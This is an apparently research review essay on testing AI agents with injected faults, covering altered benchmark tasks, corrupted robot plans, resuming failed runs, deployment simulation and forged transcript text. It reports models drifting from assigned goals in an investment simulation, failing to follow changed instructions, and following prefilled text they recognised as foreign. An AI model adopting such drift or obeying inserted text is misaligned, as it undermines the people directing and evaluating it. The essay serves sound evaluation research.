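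Every model scored lower on the altered tasks. The average fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4%. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%. A model's loss on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its loss on the other.

Xu and colleagues attribute any difference within a pair to the altered target. But the models' output is partly random, and each version of a task was run only once, so an agent might succeed on the original and fail on the altered version by chance. Repeating the unaltered task would show how often two identical runs have different outcomes.

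### Whether the place matters more than the type

Xu and colleagues compared the importance of the target and the type of corruption by checking whether different alterations harmed the same tasks. For each alteration, they ranked 75 combinations of model and task by the drop in score, adjusted for the model and its unaltered score, and then correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.45 for alterations with the same target, 0.37 for those of the same type, and 0.39 for those that shared neither.

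They conclude that where information is altered matters more than how. The evidence for this is slight, because the difference between 0.45 and 0.37 has a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.15. The correlations also describe only which tasks suffer, not how large the losses are. On Toolathlon, by far the most damaging alteration was removing information from the user's request, which combines a particular target with a particular type of change. On APEX-Agents, several alterations to procedures and several additions of irrelevant material did similar damage. "Where" refers to the source of the information, so the finding doesn't show whether early or late interventions expose more failures.

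The location of a fault can matter because it determines whether the agent gets an error message. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description cut the success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool cut it by 5.3. Each figure is based on 19 altered tasks, so the drops represent net losses of four tasks and one task, respectively. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a tool with a false description still runs. In one example, a tool for reading text files was falsely described as working only with certain file types.

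### The cost of recovery and how often agents noticed

An agent can also succeed after a long detour, which a success rate doesn't show. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on altered tasks, it used 73% more tokens on average than on the originals. Its successes per million tokens fell by 44%, counting the tokens from failed runs too. The median number of tokens per success hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase in the average. Successful runs used the most tokens when tool contracts were incorrect, partly because agents kept guessing at the correct inputs.

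To see whether agents noticed the alterations, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed on an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27, the agent never wrote that anything might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it identified a problem and gave up. The agent did not suggest in any of the 30 runs that the input had been altered. In 13 of them, its first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work.

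One task asked how much value an acquisition would create. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times earnings, and the buyer was paying 4.5 times earnings for a target that earned $466 million, so the correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. Xu and colleagues deleted 17.1 from the earlier conversation but left it in two places in the agent's documents. The agent searched the documents only for the earnings figure, calculated 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0, and reported the purchase price as the value created. It could have avoided this failure by reading further or asking the user.

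The 30 runs can't show how often agents notice alterations in general, because they exclude any agent that noticed one and recovered. They also come from a single model, and the labels record only doubts that the agent wrote down. The instructions for generating alterations required the altered text to read naturally and contain no hint of a test, which probably made the alterations harder to notice.

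As in ReliabilityBench, the researchers chose the types of fault and their frequencies. Each task appears once with each of the 12 alterations, so the average loss gives all 12 equal weight. In a company whose users often omit details but whose tool descriptions are always accurate, the average loss could be quite different.

### Alpha: faults after the model has made its plan

A change made later in the run tests the model only if the model can still respond to it. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compared Llama 3, a language model, with a scripted planner in 150 simulated runs, 75 for each. A robot arm had to pick up a red block and put it in a target area. Each pair of runs used the same starting position, random seed and fault.

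The language model writes a complete plan in a structured text format before the arm moves. If the text breaks the format, a checking program rejects it and the arm does nothing. The scripted planner passes its plan directly to the controller without converting it to text.

| Fault | Pairs | Successes, scripted planner | Successes, language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated block positions | 15 | 15 | 15 |
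| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Targets moved out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated positions and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted plan text | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 48 (64%) | 33 (44%) |

Without the corrupted plans, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs (55%). Joy concludes that the language model shows no deficit in reasoning under physical faults, but the design could hardly have revealed one. In 40 of the 60 pairs, the fault condition led either to success every time or to failure every time. In the other 20, the shared random seed determined whether the grip slipped, and neither planner could try to pick the block up again.

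The matched comparison is still useful because it shows that most of the language model's failures were not its fault. Without the scripted planner, a tester might have blamed the model for dropped blocks. The planner serves much the same purpose as Kang and colleagues' validation policy, although a policy that could pick up a dropped block might have shown that some of those failures were avoidable.

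The corrupted plans account for the whole difference between the planners, but they didn't test the model's decisions, because the tester damaged the text after the model had written it and the program never asked for a new plan. The scripted planner skipped the stage where the damage occurred, so its 15 successes don't show that it would have handled the same fault better. One lesson from this test is that the program should request another plan when it rejects one.

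Joy set the strength of the faults by formula, without using records from working robots. The simulated faults could also be weaker or stronger than intended. Joy requested delays of between 0.56 and 1.5 seconds in the block's position, but the simulation had only half a second of history, so all three settings produced the same delay. At the lowest setting for plan corruption, the formula would damage about 46% of plans, yet all five runs failed. At that rate, five failures in five runs would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, which suggests that plans were corrupted more often than intended.

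### Starting in the middle of a run

To test how a model handles a situation late in its work, a tester can save a partly completed run and let the model continue from there. *Recovery-Bench* does this with failed runs. It restores the environment an earlier agent left behind and gives the new agent the earlier agent's history of actions. The states are reachable because an agent produced them, much like the states in Lan and colleagues' relay tests with robots.

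Models performed very differently from these starts than from fresh ones. GPT-5 did worse than other models on fresh tasks but improved considerably in the recovery tests. Letta (2025), the company behind the benchmark, attributes the difficulty to both the failed agent's changes to the environment and the mistakes left in the history. Testing a model with the changed environment but no history, and with the history but a clean environment, would help separate the two, although in the second test the history would not match the environment.

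Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models take over a simulated investment fund. The instructions were to maximise profit, while messages during the run urged the agent to reduce emissions instead. Menon and colleagues measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (B₁ − B₂) / B,

where B₁ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B₂ the money in stocks that conflict with it, and B the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, with 70% in stocks that serve the goal, the drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

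When the newer models worked alone for 30 steps, their drift stayed at or near zero, but GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue one of GPT-4o-mini's 30-step runs for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly adopted the drift and increased it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

This shows that a model can be reliable in its own runs and unreliable after a takeover, but not that the authorship of the history caused the difference. The models inherited both a history containing bad decisions and the investments those decisions had produced, so part of the drift could come from not selling the inherited stocks. In a related experiment, several models invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings.

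Menon and colleagues also tested models on histories they had produced themselves. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed its original instructions to ask it to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models switched immediately. The change made the transcript incoherent, because the model appeared to have ignored its instructions from the start. Without a matching test on another model's profit-seeking history, the result can't show whether a model is more likely to persist in its own behaviour than in another model's.

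Letta suggests that an agent may benefit from switching models during a single task. In a system that does so, one model would routinely take over from another mid-task, just as a self-driving system routinely takes over from a human driver.

### Transcripts from real use

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation starts from real conversations. It removes an older model's reply, has a new model write another, and checks the new reply for unwanted behaviour. Situations appear in the sample roughly in proportion to how common they are in real use, so the share of bad replies is an estimate of how often such replies will occur after release. Gupta, Xu and colleagues, and Joy chose their own faults and have no equivalent estimate.

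The company can compare its predictions with the rates it observes once the new model is in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method generally outperforms traditional evaluations. In a related project, OpenAI had five of its models write new final replies to about 100,000 public conversations. It used recent data from its own services to check how well these older conversations represented current use.

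But the new model might not have reached the same point in a conversation, because it would have written the earlier replies itself. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains more generally that runs recorded from one policy are not representative of those another policy would produce, so averaging their results gives a biased estimate. The problem is greater for agents that use many tools, because the new model may make a call that the old one never made, and the record contains no result for it.

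A partial remedy is to put more of the tested model's own writing into the history. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) tests phone-app agents by asking them for the next action at each step of a recorded run. If the agent chooses the recorded action, the test adds the agent's own reasoning to the history for the next step. Otherwise it uses the recorded history. An agent that keeps choosing correctly therefore gradually gets a history it could have produced. But the test never follows the agent after a wrong action, so it can't show whether the agent would recover.

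### Evidence that models respond to their own writing differently

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, provide a controlled comparison of authorship, though not for agents at work. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read its own answers and those of the other four in the same format. The researchers measured the uncertainty in each model's prediction of the next token by its entropy,

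H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the probability of token v. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give about 0.06.

Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was absent in models with about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. It was also nearly absent in a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. A model therefore continues another model's text with less certainty than its own, even if the text is a reasonable answer to the same prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether this makes the model more likely to fail at a task.

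Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice that someone else has written part of their side of a transcript. They first found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as independent versus blockbuster games. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's side of the transcript, and recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice and whether it identified the text as not its own when asked.

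Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on how the researchers made them, and never flagged an unaltered transcript. Whether it noticed an insertion was largely unrelated to whether it resisted it. When the researchers wrote the beginning of its answer, Claude identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway in 28% of cases. When they forged an entire earlier reply, it returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the forgery. Counting an agent's written doubts, as Xu and colleagues did, may therefore miss cases where an edited transcript changes the agent's behaviour.

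The models resisted inserted text far more often when it contradicted their preferences than when it agreed with them. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models more likely to identify it but had little consistent effect on resistance. The content of the forged text seems to have affected behaviour more than its style did.

The same problem affects safety tests that start with the model already misbehaving. The tester writes earlier messages in which the model has begun to do something harmful, then observes whether it continues. When Wang and colleagues asked afterwards who had written those messages, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases. A model that refuses to continue might therefore be reacting to the forgery, and could still misbehave in a run that was entirely its own. The researchers had no examples of misbehaviour that the model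 had produced itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own messages in these tests.

In longer agent transcripts, models often relied on clues unrelated to authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful programming runs as their own than unsuccessful ones. A testing program had added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed its answers. A tester who restores a saved transcript should therefore compare the exact text sent to the model with the original, including hidden formatting.

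Wang and colleagues also replaced single replies in otherwise fixed conversations, to avoid differences in tasks and formats. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at telling original replies from replacements, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But models almost never mentioned a replacement when they were simply asked to continue. The conversations came from public collections, and if the original replies did too, the tested model wrote neither the originals nor the replacements.

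No published study appears to have changed only the authorship of an agent's history and then compared how often the agent fails at its task. A tester could do this by pausing an agent partway through a job and continuing two copies of the run from the same files. One copy would keep the original transcript. In the other, a different model would reword the agent's messages while preserving their meaning and leaving the actions and tool results unchanged. If the failure rates were similar over many such pairs, testers could have more confidence in using transcripts that the tested agent didn't write.
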